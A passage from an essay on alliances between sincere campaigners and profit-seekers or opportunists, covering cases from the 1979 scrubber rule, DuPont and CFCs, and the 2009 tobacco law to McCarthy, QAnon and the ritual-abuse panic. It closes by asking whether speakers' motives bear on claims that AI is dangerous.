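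The high-sulphur mines kept their customers. The older industrial states also gained, because the rule made it more expensive for factories and power stations to move south or west. Crandall cites a 1978 EPA study that estimated the rule would raise electricity rates by up to 11% in the Southwest but only 0.3% in the industrial Midwest.

Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler made this alliance famous in their 1981 book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*. They thought the EPA should have considered coal washing, which removes 20 to 40% of the sulphur before the coal is burned. They concluded that the EPA's decision would cost "tens of billions of dollars" for goals it could have reached more cheaply, quickly and surely (quoted in Brady 1982).

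They also argued that the rule could make the air dirtier. It applied only to new plants, so the more a new plant cost, the longer a company would keep its old ones. An old plant that emits five pounds per million Btu releases as much in one year as the scrubbed plant in the example does in seven and a half, so even a short delay in replacing it could cancel years of improvement.

Smith and Randle, who had worked on the subject at the EPA, disagreed. They replied in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* that Ackerman and Hassler had mostly analysed the EPA's 1978 proposal, which required 90% removal from nearly all coal. The final rule let plants with cleaner coal remove less, often with cheaper dry scrubbers. Using a model, the EPA had projected that the proposal would raise Midwest emissions by 171,000 tons a year by 1995, compared with the 1971 rule, and that the final rule would cut them by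 186,000 tons there and 14% nationally. Smith and Randle added that washing wasn't reliably cheaper than scrubbing, and that building enough washing plants might take until the 1990s.

Smith had managed one of the EPA's studies of the rule, so he was defending his own work. But he and Randle were right that the final rule was better than the proposal. The projected fall in the Midwest depended on dry scrubbers being as cheap as the EPA expected, and when Ackerman and Hassler wrote, no power company had run one at full scale.

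Companies also mostly didn't build the plants that the two sides were arguing about. Demand for electricity grew slowly in the Midwest and Northeast, so the old plants kept running. By 1985, units that didn't meet even the 1971 standard produced 83% of power plants' sulphur dioxide. Congress had already exempted old plants from the national standard in 1970, so the scrubber rule was only partly to blame, but it made replacing them more expensive. According to NYU Law's description of their book on these exemptions, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke estimate that the old plants' emissions killed hundreds of thousands of people.

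Total emissions did fall during the 1980s, partly because states imposed their own limits on some old plants. Congress dealt with the old plants as a group in 1990. It set a national cap of roughly nine million tons a year from 2000 and gave power companies tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A company could install a scrubber, switch coal, close a plant or buy allowances from another company that had cut its emissions more cheaply.

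The old coalition had weakened by then. The number of miners in eastern coalfields had dropped from about 202,000 to 115,000 in ten years, and a proposal to compensate high-sulphur miners who lost their jobs failed in the Senate by one vote. The coal states still won bonus allowances for plants that chose scrubbers over cleaner coal. Joskow and Schmalensee also found that the 1990 law only appeared to repeal the old scrubber requirement, because any replacement had to keep every plant's emissions within what the old rule allowed, and only installing a scrubber could guarantee that.

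### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

DuPont, the chemical company that sold about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. It then spent more than a decade opposing most restrictions. Its position changed in stages:

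- **1980.** DuPont helped to found an industry group to resist new rules on CFCs. At around the same time it stopped its research into substitutes.
- **September 1986.** British scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before. DuPont announced that it would support an international limit on CFC production.
- **September 1987.** Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that would halve production by about the end of the century. DuPont had objected to cuts that deep, but accepted the treaty.
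- **March 1988.** DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later the company called for a total phase-out. A scientific panel had just reported that ozone over some populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969.

DuPont said science alone had persuaded it to stop making ozone-destroying chemicals. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all".

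Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont supported restrictions on CFCs partly because it stood to profit. American manufacturers had stopped using CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s, which left DuPont with too many factories and CFC prices that barely outpaced inflation for a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies could make them. But nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

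Its customers had little reason to fight, because CFCs made up little of the cost of what they sold. If a $500 refrigerator contains a dollar's worth of CFCs and the substitute costs eight dollars, the refrigerator's price rises by 1.4%.

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, told Grist (2011) that DuPont had done no research on alternatives for years before 1986. He rejects the popular account that DuPont wanted the treaty because it already had a substitute to sell. The threat of regulation led companies to look for alternatives, and the breakthroughs that made them practical came after governments had agreed to halve production. During the negotiations, he says, American producers "screamed bloody murder" that they had agreed only to something like a freeze.

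Parson traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 paper whose writers had interviewed executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. Maxwell seems to have co-written that paper. The 1997 article is more careful, reporting that European companies suspected a breakthrough but that DuPont had made only limited progress.

The two accounts therefore agree more than they seem to. Parson is more convincing about 1987, because a company ready to profit from a ban wouldn't have objected to a 50% cut. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves report that DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to make the change. The hope of selling substitutes probably explains why DuPont could accept a slow phase-out and later wanted a faster one. By 1991 DuPont had substitutes to sell and was encouraging the EPA to speed up the timetable, and the United States moved its deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

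DuPont also had a simpler commercial reason to prefer a treaty. The NRDC had sued the EPA, which agreed in a settlement to decide by 1986 whether to restrict domestic CFC production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* says American companies would have been at a disadvantage if they alone had to stop making CFCs. Without the lawsuit, DuPont might have been content with no rules.

DuPont didn't get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, a group of substitutes that also damaged the ozone layer. Electronics companies, some of DuPont's most profitable customers, started cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or found ways to avoid cleaning them. Falkner (2005) argues that companies that used CFCs became increasingly important once governments had to put the treaty into practice.

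The treaty worked. WMO, the UN's weather agency, reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the amount of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. Scientists projected in 2022 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, although the size of the hole in any one year also depends on the weather.

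HFCs, the next generation of substitutes, spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. By 2018 governments were phasing those out too, and Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, was selling a replacement called HFOs. Smaller firms sold natural refrigerants, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours had asked the EPA to help it get a "level playing field" against these competitors.

### The Sierra Club's gas money

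The Sierra Club's later campaign against coal, Beyond Coal, also benefited a gas company. Between 2007 and 2010 the club accepted about $26 million from natural gas donors, mostly people and companies connected with Chesapeake Energy and its chief executive, Aubrey McClendon. Gas competes with coal as a fuel for generating electricity, so closing coal plants could increase demand for Chesapeake's gas. Members learned of the gifts only in February 2012, when *Time* magazine was about to report them.

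McClendon had also tried using a front group. In 2007 Chesapeake paid for a Texas campaign under the name Texas Clean Sky Coalition, with advertisements that called coal filthy. The claim was true, and McClendon may have believed it, which would make him a mixed actor. The Sierra Club had opposed coal plants before he started giving, so his money expanded a campaign its members already wanted.

The gifts were more of a problem for the club's position on gas. Carl Pope, its executive director at the time, appeared in public with McClendon and promoted gas as a bridge to renewable energy. Meanwhile, members in New York and Pennsylvania were fighting fracking, in which companies force water, sand and chemicals into rock to release gas. They had reason to suspect that the donations had influenced their leaders. Pope could have reached the same view without the gifts, since burning gas produces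 about half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal and hardly any sulphur dioxide. Many environmentalists agreed with him then. But because the gifts were kept secret, members could not judge for themselves.

Michael Brune replaced Pope in 2010 and ended the arrangement that August. He said he had turned down roughly another $30 million. The next year, Michael Bloomberg's foundation became a new donor to Beyond Coal, pledging $50 million. In 2012 the club started a campaign called Beyond Natural Gas.

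Coal produced about half of America's electricity in 2007 and about 15% in 2024. Power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 5.17 million tons in 2010 to 0.60 million in 2024, according to EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025), and their mercury emissions fell from 26.8 tons in 2010 to 2.4 in 2023. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2023 that fine particles from coal plants killed more than 40,000 Americans a year in the early 2000s and about 1,600 in 2020.

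Beyond Coal was only partly responsible for the fall in coal use. Trevor Houser and colleagues at Columbia University estimated in 2017 that cheap gas explained about half of the decline. New pollution rules also made old plants expensive to keep open. The campaign's lawyers probably mattered most where a company was already unsure whether a plant was worth saving. McClendon may have hurt coal more by drilling for gas than by paying coal's opponents, and he didn't profit as he had hoped. So many companies drilled that the price of gas collapsed, and Chesapeake went bankrupt in 2020.

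Some of the gain has since been lost. Sulphur dioxide from coal plants rose by more than 18% in 2025, to 705,000 tons, according to *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026). Gas wells and pipelines also leak methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, which cancels some of the climate benefit of replacing coal. By 2012 the Sierra Club was free to campaign about these leaks, but doing so would have been awkward while McClendon was funding the club.

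### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, the Altria company that makes Marlboro, spent decades denying or playing down the dangers of smoking. In the early 2000s it began to support regulation of tobacco by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which wanted the FDA to regulate tobacco because smoking kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, negotiated with the company over a bill. Congress passed the bill in June 2009 as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next largest cigarette companies, opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

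The nickname had some basis. Marlboro had about 40% of the American market, far more than any other brand. The law restricted advertising, which smaller brands need to win over Marlboro smokers. It also let products already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market, but required later ones to get FDA authorization. Both provisions are on Yandle's list of clues.

Other provisions fit the theory less well. Companies pay for the FDA's tobacco work in proportion to their market share, so Philip Morris pays the most. The ban on flavoured cigarettes exempted menthol, reportedly in part to keep Philip Morris's support, but the exemption was worth most to Lorillard, whose main brand was the menthol cigarette Newport. Philip Morris may also have wanted respectability as much as protection from rivals. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the company's internal documents and concluded in 2005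 that it supported regulation as part of an effort to repair a public image that was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale.

The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 11% in 2023, but it is hard to tell how much of that decline the law caused. Smoking had been falling since the 1960s, when over 40% of adults smoked. Congress had also raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack two months before it passed the law, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes.

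The flavour ban is easier to study because it took effect on a single day and applied only to some products. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues found in 2017 that it was associated with a 17% fall in the probability that a teenager smoked cigarettes. Some teenagers switched to products the ban didn't cover, including menthol cigarettes and cigars, so overall tobacco use fell by only 6%. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, but the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

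Marlboro stayed on sale without passing the FDA's review of new products, while e-cigarettes, which are less harmful than cigarettes, had to go through that expensive process, and most of them failed. Philip Morris hadn't necessarily planned this, since Congress had apparently overlooked e-cigarettes, but it still gained. In 2023 its parent company, Altria, paid about $2.75 billion for NJOY, which owned one of the few e-cigarettes that the FDA had authorised.

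Marlboro's market share is still a little over 40%, so the law didn't produce the monopoly that its critics predicted. Altria now sells about half as many cigarettes as in 2009 but earns roughly twice as much from them, mainly because it has raised prices. The law may have helped by discouraging cheaper competitors, but cigarette companies could raise prices long before 2009 because smokers find it hard to quit.

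### When did the profit-seeker help?

| Case | Who believed | Who stood to profit | Result | Did the harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubber rule | Environmental groups | High-sulphur mines, older industrial states | Scrubbers on all new coal plants | Slowly; old plants kept polluting until after the 1990 cap |
| Montreal Protocol | Scientists, environmental groups | DuPont and other large chemical companies | Phase-out of CFCs | Yes; the ozone layer is recovering |
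| Beyond Coal | Sierra Club members | Gas companies | Lawsuits and campaigns against coal plants | Yes, mostly for other reasons |
| Tobacco law | Health groups | Philip Morris | FDA control of tobacco | Yes; the law's share is unclear |

Profit-seekers helped most when they could make money by replacing the harmful product. DuPont could earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, and McClendon could sell gas to a power company that closed its coal plant. The high-sulphur mines and Philip Morris were still selling harmful products. They could support a law that made those products somewhat cleaner or kept competitors out, but they had a strong incentive to resist one that would end their business.

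Even when a company's interests helped a campaign, the help lasted only until the replacement it sold came under suspicion. DuPont defended HCFCs when environmentalists wanted to ban them, and McClendon's donations became an embarrassment once Sierra Club members were fighting fracking. The Sierra Club could stop taking his money because it had no legal commitment to him, but environmentalists who had second thoughts about scrubbers would have had to persuade Congress to change the law.

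The way a rule was written also affected how much a company could distort it. The Montreal Protocol limited the production of CFCs but didn't specify a replacement, so electronics companies could choose water over anything DuPont sold. The 1990 cap on sulphur dioxide worked similarly. The scrubber rule came close to prescribing a machine, which protected dirty coal from competition, even from a cleaner fuel. The tobacco law protected products based on when they went on sale, regardless of how dangerous they were.

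Four famous cases can't show how often such alliances go wrong. It is also hard to know what the believers would have won alone. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no authority to regulate tobacco, and several bills to give it that authority failed before 2009. Health groups may have had to choose between a law that suited Philip Morris and no law for several more years. The Senate passed the final version 79 to 17, which suggests that by then the groups could have asked for more.

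The same comparison applies to companies that would profit from AI safety laws. Auditors resemble the mines, because they would earn their fees whether or not the audits made a model safer. A developer whose models really were easier to control would be more like DuPont in 1991. It would gain from a strict limit on dangerous behaviour, and would probably start to object when someone found a fault in its own models.

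## What happened when opportunists took up a popular fear?

DuPont and Philip Morris wanted to protect their sales, but other opportunists have taken up a fear to win elections, weaken a rival country, recruit followers or collect donations. The danger wasn't always as real as that of cigarettes. In five American cases, the feared dangers ranged from Soviet espionage, which secret telegrams confirmed, to organised satanic child abuse, which investigators never found.

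### Soviet spies and Joseph McCarthy

In 1943 the US Army started a project, later known as Venona, to read coded telegrams between Moscow and Soviet officials in America. The code relied on sheets of random numbers that Soviet clerks were supposed to use only once. During the war they used some sheets twice, which eventually let American code-breakers read parts of about 2,900 messages.

The telegrams showed that the Soviet Union had recruited sources in almost every important part of the American government. Haynes and Klehr, in *Venona*, count 349 people in the United States with covert ties to Soviet intelligence. They included Harry Dexter White, the second most powerful official at the Treasury, and several people working on the atomic bomb. Nearly 200 of the 349 appeared only under cover names, so officials had to assume that some of them still had government jobs.

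The fear of spies was well founded when Joseph McCarthy, a Republican senator from Wisconsin, took it up in February 1950. He told an audience in West Virginia that he had a list of Communists in the State Department. Within two weeks he had changed the number he claimed were on the list from 205 to 57, and then to 81.

Klehr's *Was Joe McCarthy Right?* (2013) compares McCarthy's claims with the Venona telegrams. Klehr thinks McCarthy was right that Soviet spying was extensive, that the American Communist Party helped with it, and that Presidents Roosevelt and Truman were slow to react. But virtually none of the people McCarthy accused appear in the telegrams, and documents from Russian archives later confirmed only a few more of his names. Nothing in the telegrams supports McCarthy's claim that George Marshall and Dean Acheson, two of Truman's secretaries of state, belonged to a Communist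 conspiracy. This criticism is credible because Klehr considers Soviet espionage a grave threat and has spent years arguing with historians who play it down.

McCarthy's handling of information suggests that he didn't much care whether his charges were true. It is better evidence than his false accusations, which a sincere but careless person might also have made. He ran a Senate investigations subcommittee in 1953 and 1954, and the Senate historian Donald Ritchie edited the transcripts of its closed hearings. Ritchie (2004), in *Are you now or have you ever been?*, describes how McCarthy rephrased witnesses' answers to make them sound sinister, then gave reporters his own version while the transcripts stayed secret. The subcommittee held 117 closed hearings in 1953, up from six the year before, and its staff couldn't keep up. Robert Kennedy, who worked there, wrote that "no real research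 was ever done". The composer Aaron Copland defended himself well in private, and Ritchie thinks that is why McCarthy kept him out of the public hearings.

Nearly 500 people testified behind closed doors to Joseph McCarthy's subcommittee. None went to prison over their testimony, but many lost their jobs for refusing to answer questions, according to Senator Susan Collins' *Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations Releases McCarthy Era Records*. JTA's *McCarthy's Conduct of Fort Monmouth Hearings Hit in Bar Report* attributes the suspension of 42 civilian employees at an Army base in New Jersey, 38 of them Jewish, to his hearings there. Nearly all of them got their jobs back. But McCarthy wasn't responsible for every injustice of the period. Time's *Toward a McCarthaginian Peace* reports that the Army had already suspended 33 employees for its own reasons. Halfway through the hearings at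 the base, McCarthy announced that "potential espionage" would be enough, and the hearings never proved any actual espionage.

McCarthy also did little to catch spies. Venona had already led investigators to the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, and McCarthy had no part in the cases against Alger Hiss, a senior diplomat, or Julius Rosenberg, who ran a spy ring. By 1950 Soviet intelligence had closed most of its American operations, although nobody in Washington knew that.

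McCarthy's methods damaged the credibility of sincere anti-communists for decades. Klehr argues that real spies could pass themselves off as McCarthy's victims, and that well-meaning people concluded that anti-communism as a whole was hysteria. By the 1980s, many historians believed that Soviet espionage had been minor. Haynes and Klehr also blame the Vietnam War, which critics saw as a product of anti-communism, so McCarthy was only partly responsible for the loss of credibility.

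The government made things worse by keeping the Venona telegrams secret until 1995. As History News Network's *Venona Ten Years Later* (2005) explains, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought that publishing them in 1950 would have prevented both McCarthy's excesses and the left's disbelief. He may have been too hopeful. The FBI doubted that half-decoded messages full of cover names would convince a jury, and some historians still rejected them after 1995. But secrecy achieved little, because two Soviet agents had told Moscow about the project early on. Publication would at least have let the public check the names McCarthy gave against more reliable ones.

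### The Soviet Union and the nuclear freeze

*Freeze!* (Cortright, 2022) reports that 70% of Americans told Gallup in September 1981 that nuclear war was a real possibility. They had good reasons to worry, since the two superpowers owned tens of thousands of warheads and officials in the Reagan administration talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. The danger may have been greater than the public knew. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* describes an official report on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. American intelligence agencies had given too little weight to evidence that Soviet leaders genuinely feared a surprise attack. Historians still disagree about how close the exercise came to starting a war.

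In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Her idea became the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. On 12 June 1982, between half a million and a million people marched for disarmament in New York. Wittner records in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the freeze won referendums that autumn in nine of the ten states that voted on it.

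The Soviet government saw an opportunity in the peace movement. *Young Releases FBI Report* (1983), which a Florida congressman published in the Congressional Record that March, sets out what the FBI knew. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had asked their contacts in the movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. Moscow also directed the World Peace Council, an international front organisation, and American Communists ran its US branch. The branch had at least one seat on the committee that organised the June march, and one of its officials handled the logistics.

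The Communists on the committee wanted the march to criticise only American weapons. Other members objected, and the committee compromised on an official announcement that addressed every nuclear power but said that its "primary focus" was the US government. This is the clearest effect of Soviet influence in the FBI's account, though the committee also had another reason to focus on Washington, which still needed persuading, while the Soviet Union already said it supported a freeze.

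Moscow's interest in peace had limits, which is good evidence that it was exploiting the cause. When West European peace groups planned a 1983 conference that would hold both sides equally responsible, the head of the Soviet Peace Committee announced that Eastern bloc groups would not attend. East Germany arrested twelve pacifists who had applied to go.

The FBI still concluded that the Soviets neither controlled the march nor were mainly responsible for its size. Most marchers belonged to independent groups and had legitimate concerns about nuclear weapons. The bureau also believed that the Soviets did not dominate the wider movement. It warned that Moscow could benefit without being in control, and that the Soviet contribution was impossible to measure exactly because Moscow was promoting what many Americans already wanted.

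President Reagan went further than the FBI. At a press conference in November 1982, he said that the overwhelming majority of freeze supporters were sincere, but that "foreign agents" had been sent to "help instigate and help create" the movement. In January his national security adviser sent him a memo, now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982) folder, with FBI testimony that supposedly directly supported his statement. The testimony supported the claim that Soviet agents were involved, but in one quoted passage Edward O'Malley of the FBI declined to credit the Communist groups with the large turnout in New York. O'Malley also said that the KGB had not manipulated the American movement "significantly", according to Time's *The KGB*.

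The dates didn't fit Reagan's claim either. One of his sources, a *Reader's Digest* article, connected the freeze campaign to a speech by the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in early 1981. Forsberg replied in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* that the campaign had published its founding document in April 1980. Two Soviet visitors did speak at the campaign's 1981 conference, by public invitation, but they were unenthusiastic about a freeze and urged the Americans to ratify an existing treaty instead.

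Reagan had political reasons to discredit the movement. His communications director later recalled that officials saw it as a dagger aimed at their defence programme. Robert McFarlane, who organised the White House's campaign against the movement, feared it could affect the 1984 election. Reagan may have believed the charge anyway. He was right that the Soviets were trying to exploit the movement but wrong to conclude that they had helped create it.

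The charge doesn't seem to have hurt the campaign much. Wittner cites five polls from 1983 in which an average of 72% of Americans supported a freeze, almost the same as in 1982. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in the spring of 1983. Unlike the anti-communists of the 1950s, Forsberg and her colleagues waited only four months before the public could read the FBI's evidence.

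Friendlier politicians may have done the nuclear freeze campaign more damage. The campaign had planned to spend years organising locally before turning to Congress, but legislators introduced their own resolutions, and amendments made the text muddled and contradictory. Every major Democratic candidate for president in 1984 endorsed the freeze. When Reagan easily beat Walter Mondale, some people concluded that voters had rejected the freeze. By then Reagan was also campaigning as a man of peace and had started saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

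Wittner and Cortright, both sympathetic to the movement, think it helped push Reagan towards the arms treaties of his second term. Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 explains the treaties at least as well, although Wittner argues that Western peace campaigners had influenced Gorbachev too. Whether a freeze would have made war less likely is a separate question. Reagan argued that it would preserve a Soviet lead and weaken America's negotiating position. His supporters and opponents could have settled that only by comparing arsenals, not by citing the KGB's opinion of the freeze.

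### QAnon and #SaveTheChildren

QAnon is a conspiracy theory that began online in 2017. Its followers believe that a secret group of powerful, devil-worshipping child abusers runs much of the world. In the summer of 2020 they started using the slogan #SaveTheChildren, which resembles the name of an unrelated, century-old charity. The slogan appealed to many parents who had never heard of QAnon, and people marched under it in dozens of cities that August.

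Trafficking is a real crime. Polaris, the anti-trafficking group that ran the national hotline, counted 10,583 situations of trafficking and 16,658 victims in *Human Trafficking Trends in 2020* (2022). Its *Analysis of 2020 National Human Trafficking Hotline Data* cautions that the group doesn't know how many cases go unreported, or whether every reported case would meet the legal definition.

But the version of trafficking that spread online was quite different. In July 2020, internet users noticed that the furniture company Wayfair was selling very expensive cabinets with girls' names, and decided that it was shipping missing children. Wayfair said they were industrial cabinets at the correct price. Polaris's *Social Media/Online* explains that stories about kidnappers and windowless vans describe rare cases and can distract people from how trafficking usually happens. Abusers are often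 relatives, boyfriends or other people the child trusts. The FBI has recorded an average of fewer than 350 people under 21 abducted by strangers each year. Over a fifth of the victims in Polaris's 2020 count were in labour trafficking, which hardly featured in the marches.

The false stories made more work for people trying to help trafficking victims. Polaris said the extreme volume of contacts about Wayfair had made it harder to support others who needed the hotline, according to Colorado Times Recorder's *QAnon Child Abduction Conspiracies Impede Colorado Efforts to Stop Actual Human Trafficking*. In late August the hotline received another burst of reports, this time about text messages mentioning an unclaimed package. Nobody seems to have published a count of the real victims who couldn't get through.

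One widely repeated figure is misleading. The Star's *Report it, don't share it* (2020) links viral conspiracy theories to a surge in reports, citing a hotline for missing and exploited children that received 1.6 million reports in May 2020, up from roughly 700,000 in May 2019. The Wayfair posts can't explain that increase because they didn't appear until July 2020. Also, most reports to the hotline come from technology companies that have found abusive images, not from worried members of the public.

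Polaris' *Trafficking Hotline* page warned that such stories could also get people harassed when strangers mistook them for victims. One young woman who shared a name with a cabinet had to post a video saying that she wasn't missing. In October dozens of anti-trafficking organisations signed an open letter saying that anyone who gave credibility to QAnon's claims was harming their work.

The people who spread the slogan are hard to sort into believers and exploiters. Some QAnon promoters sold books and merchandise, and the slogan helped them reach new followers as social media companies were removing QAnon accounts. Many others who spread it were frightened parents. Vanessa DeMott, a candidate for Colorado's state senate, called the Wayfair theory "worth a conversation" and defended it again after journalists had debunked it. She may have been courting voters, but she could also have believed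 it.

### The Tea Party's fundraisers

The Tea Party began in early 2009 as a protest against government spending, and its supporters feared that debt would ruin the country. The federal deficit that year was about $1.4 trillion, nearly a tenth of the economy. The supporters were right that the debt would keep growing, and it has risen from about half of annual national output to roughly all of it. But the runaway inflation some of them predicted didn't arrive in the 2010s, and economists still disagree about how much debt is too much.

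Local Tea Party groups met in libraries and churches and had little money, while political committees run by professional consultants raised millions in the movement's name. The *Washington Post* reported in April 2014 that the committees of six major Tea Party organisations had so far spent $37.5 million on that year's elections. Less than $7 million of that had gone directly to helping candidates, and nearly $18 million to fundraising and direct mail.

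In January 2015, *Politico* identified 33 smaller and more obscure committees that had appealed to Tea Party supporters and raised a total of $43 million for the 2014 elections, about three-quarters of it from small donors. They spent $3 million on advertisements and contributions for candidates and $39.5 million on operating expenses. About $6 million of those expenses went to firms that the committees' operators owned or managed.

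Raising small donations by post is expensive, and a new committee may honestly spend most of its early income on finding donors. That could explain some of these figures, but it's a poor excuse for Conservative StrikeForce, which in 2013 asked people to help Ken Cuccinelli, the Republican candidate for governor of Virginia. It raised about $2.2 million that year and gave his campaign $10,000. Cuccinelli lost narrowly, sued, and received $85,000 in a settlement. Kelley Rogers, a consultant who ran the committee's fundraising, later pleaded guilty to wire fraud over this and similar schemes and got three years in prison. Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence that somebody was exploiting a cause.

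Paul Jossey, a lawyer who had worked for one of these committees, wrote in 2016 that they had killed the Tea Party by draining its supporters' money. The committees certainly cheated donors, many of them elderly. But the movement didn't need the consultants for its biggest success, in 2010, when Republicans gained 63 seats in the House. The economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained on 15 April 2009, the day of the first big rallies, with places where it stayed dry. The dry places had larger crowds and gave Republicans more votes in 2010.

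The Tea Party may have faded mainly because its supporters cared about other things more than debt. Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson interviewed members and found that most wanted to keep Social Security and Medicare, two of the government's largest expenses. The deficit also grew under President Trump before the pandemic, and few supporters marched against it. That casts doubt on how deep their concern was, but it doesn't change how much the country owes.

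### The ritual-abuse panic

In August 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told police that a teacher at the McMartin preschool had molested her son. The police wrote to about 200 families and asked them to question their children. Staff at a child-abuse centre then interviewed some 400 children and concluded that more than 350 were victims. Some children described secret tunnels, animal sacrifices and satanic ceremonies. Over the next decade, parents, therapists and prosecutors made similar accusations across America and in Britain.

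Most of them seem to have been sincere. Kenneth Lanning, the FBI's specialist on crimes against children, wrote that he tended to believe the stories when he first heard them in 1983. By 1992 he had studied hundreds, and he reported little or no evidence for organised satanic cults that abused and murdered children. In 1994 the psychologist Gail Goodman and colleagues surveyed thousands of therapists, social workers and police officers, who knew of more than 12,000 accusations of ritual abuse. Investigators had not confirmed any case of an organised satanic group abusing children. In Britain, the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine examined 84 alleged cases and found ritual in three, where abusers had used non-satanic rituals to control children.

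Abuse did happen in some of these cases, but the supposed conspiracy behind it did not exist. A later experiment showed how well-meaning adults could have produced the stories. Sena Garven and colleagues (1998) arranged for a man to visit a class of young children and read to them. A week later, they interviewed the children for less than five minutes each. With some, they used techniques from the McMartin interviews, such as praising them for the expected answer and telling them what other children had said. Those children agreed with 58% of the false accusations against the visitor, compared with 17% for children who heard only leading questions.

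The panic over devil worship began with parents and professionals who were trying to protect children, but opportunists joined in and probably made it bigger. Mike Warnke, a Christian comedian, built a career on his claim to be a former satanic high priest, until a Christian magazine showed in 1992 that he had made it up. Geraldo Rivera's television special on the subject drew a huge audience in 1988, and he apologised in 1995 for his part in the panic.

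Ray Buckey, the accused McMartin teacher, spent five years in jail before a court released him on bail, and no jury convicted him. Fran and Dan Keller, who ran a day-care centre in Texas, spent 21 years in prison before their release in 2013. The district attorney declared them innocent in 2017.

Some sincere campaigners against child abuse also lost credibility. The political scientist Ross Cheit argued in 2014 that several of the famous cases included good evidence of ordinary sexual abuse, and that describing the cases as a witch-hunt had made people too ready to disbelieve children. Other scholars dispute his reading of particular cases, but he describes the same reaction that Klehr saw after McCarthy, when people who learned that the most extreme accusations were false stopped believing the plausible ones too.

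### Sincerity, exploitation and truth

Sincere people can be wrong about a danger, as the McMartin parents were. Nor does exploitation of a fear show that the danger is imaginary. Opportunists exploited fears of Soviet spies and nuclear war, but the Soviet Union did have spies in the Treasury, and nuclear war was a real danger in 1983.

Opportunists often changed the claim they took up. McCarthy accused George Marshall, although the evidence of Soviet espionage pointed to Harry Dexter White and Klaus Fuchs. QAnon's followers looked for abused children in cabinets sold online, when children were being abused by people they knew. A critic can easily disprove the opportunist's version without learning whether the original claim is true. The better evidence usually came from people who had worked on the problem before it was popular, such as code-breakers and hotline staff. They could also be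 wrong, as the interviewers in the Manhattan Beach preschool case were, so someone had to check their methods.

Exploiters were also not always more dangerous to the people they accused than sincere believers were. McCarthy ruined careers, but none of his witnesses went to prison over what they told him. The Kellers spent 21 years in prison because of parents, therapists and prosecutors who mostly believed they were rescuing children.

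## Does a speaker's motive bear on whether AI is dangerous?

Marc Andreessen says that many people who warn about AI do it for the money. His critics can say the same about his reassurances, since his firm invests in AI. Both charges could be true whether or not AI is dangerous.

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he first pictured the benzene molecule as a ring after a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is weak evidence for a chemical structure, but later chemists confirmed the ring by experiment.

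### Attacking the speaker

The circumstantial ad hominem is a more personal version of this mistake. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, says that logic textbooks usually apply the name to any attempt to trace an opponent's view to self-interest or dogmatic bias. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, uses it more narrowly, for attacks on people whose conduct conflicts with their arguments. In one of his examples, a mother tells her son not to smoke because smoking is unhealthy, and he replies that she smokes. He has reason to doubt her sincerity, but he would be wrong to conclude that her argument is worthless, and smoking could eventually kill him if he acts on that conclusion.

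Walton judges such an attack by asking whether the speaker's words and conduct really conflict, and whether the speaker can explain the conflict. He also asks whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility, and whether the critic is calling the speaker less credible or the claim false. Dario Amodei is open to this kind of attack because he warns about AI and also builds it. He can reply that his rivals would build it without him. A critic who finds that reply too convenient can reasonably trust him less, but can't conclude from this that AI is safe.

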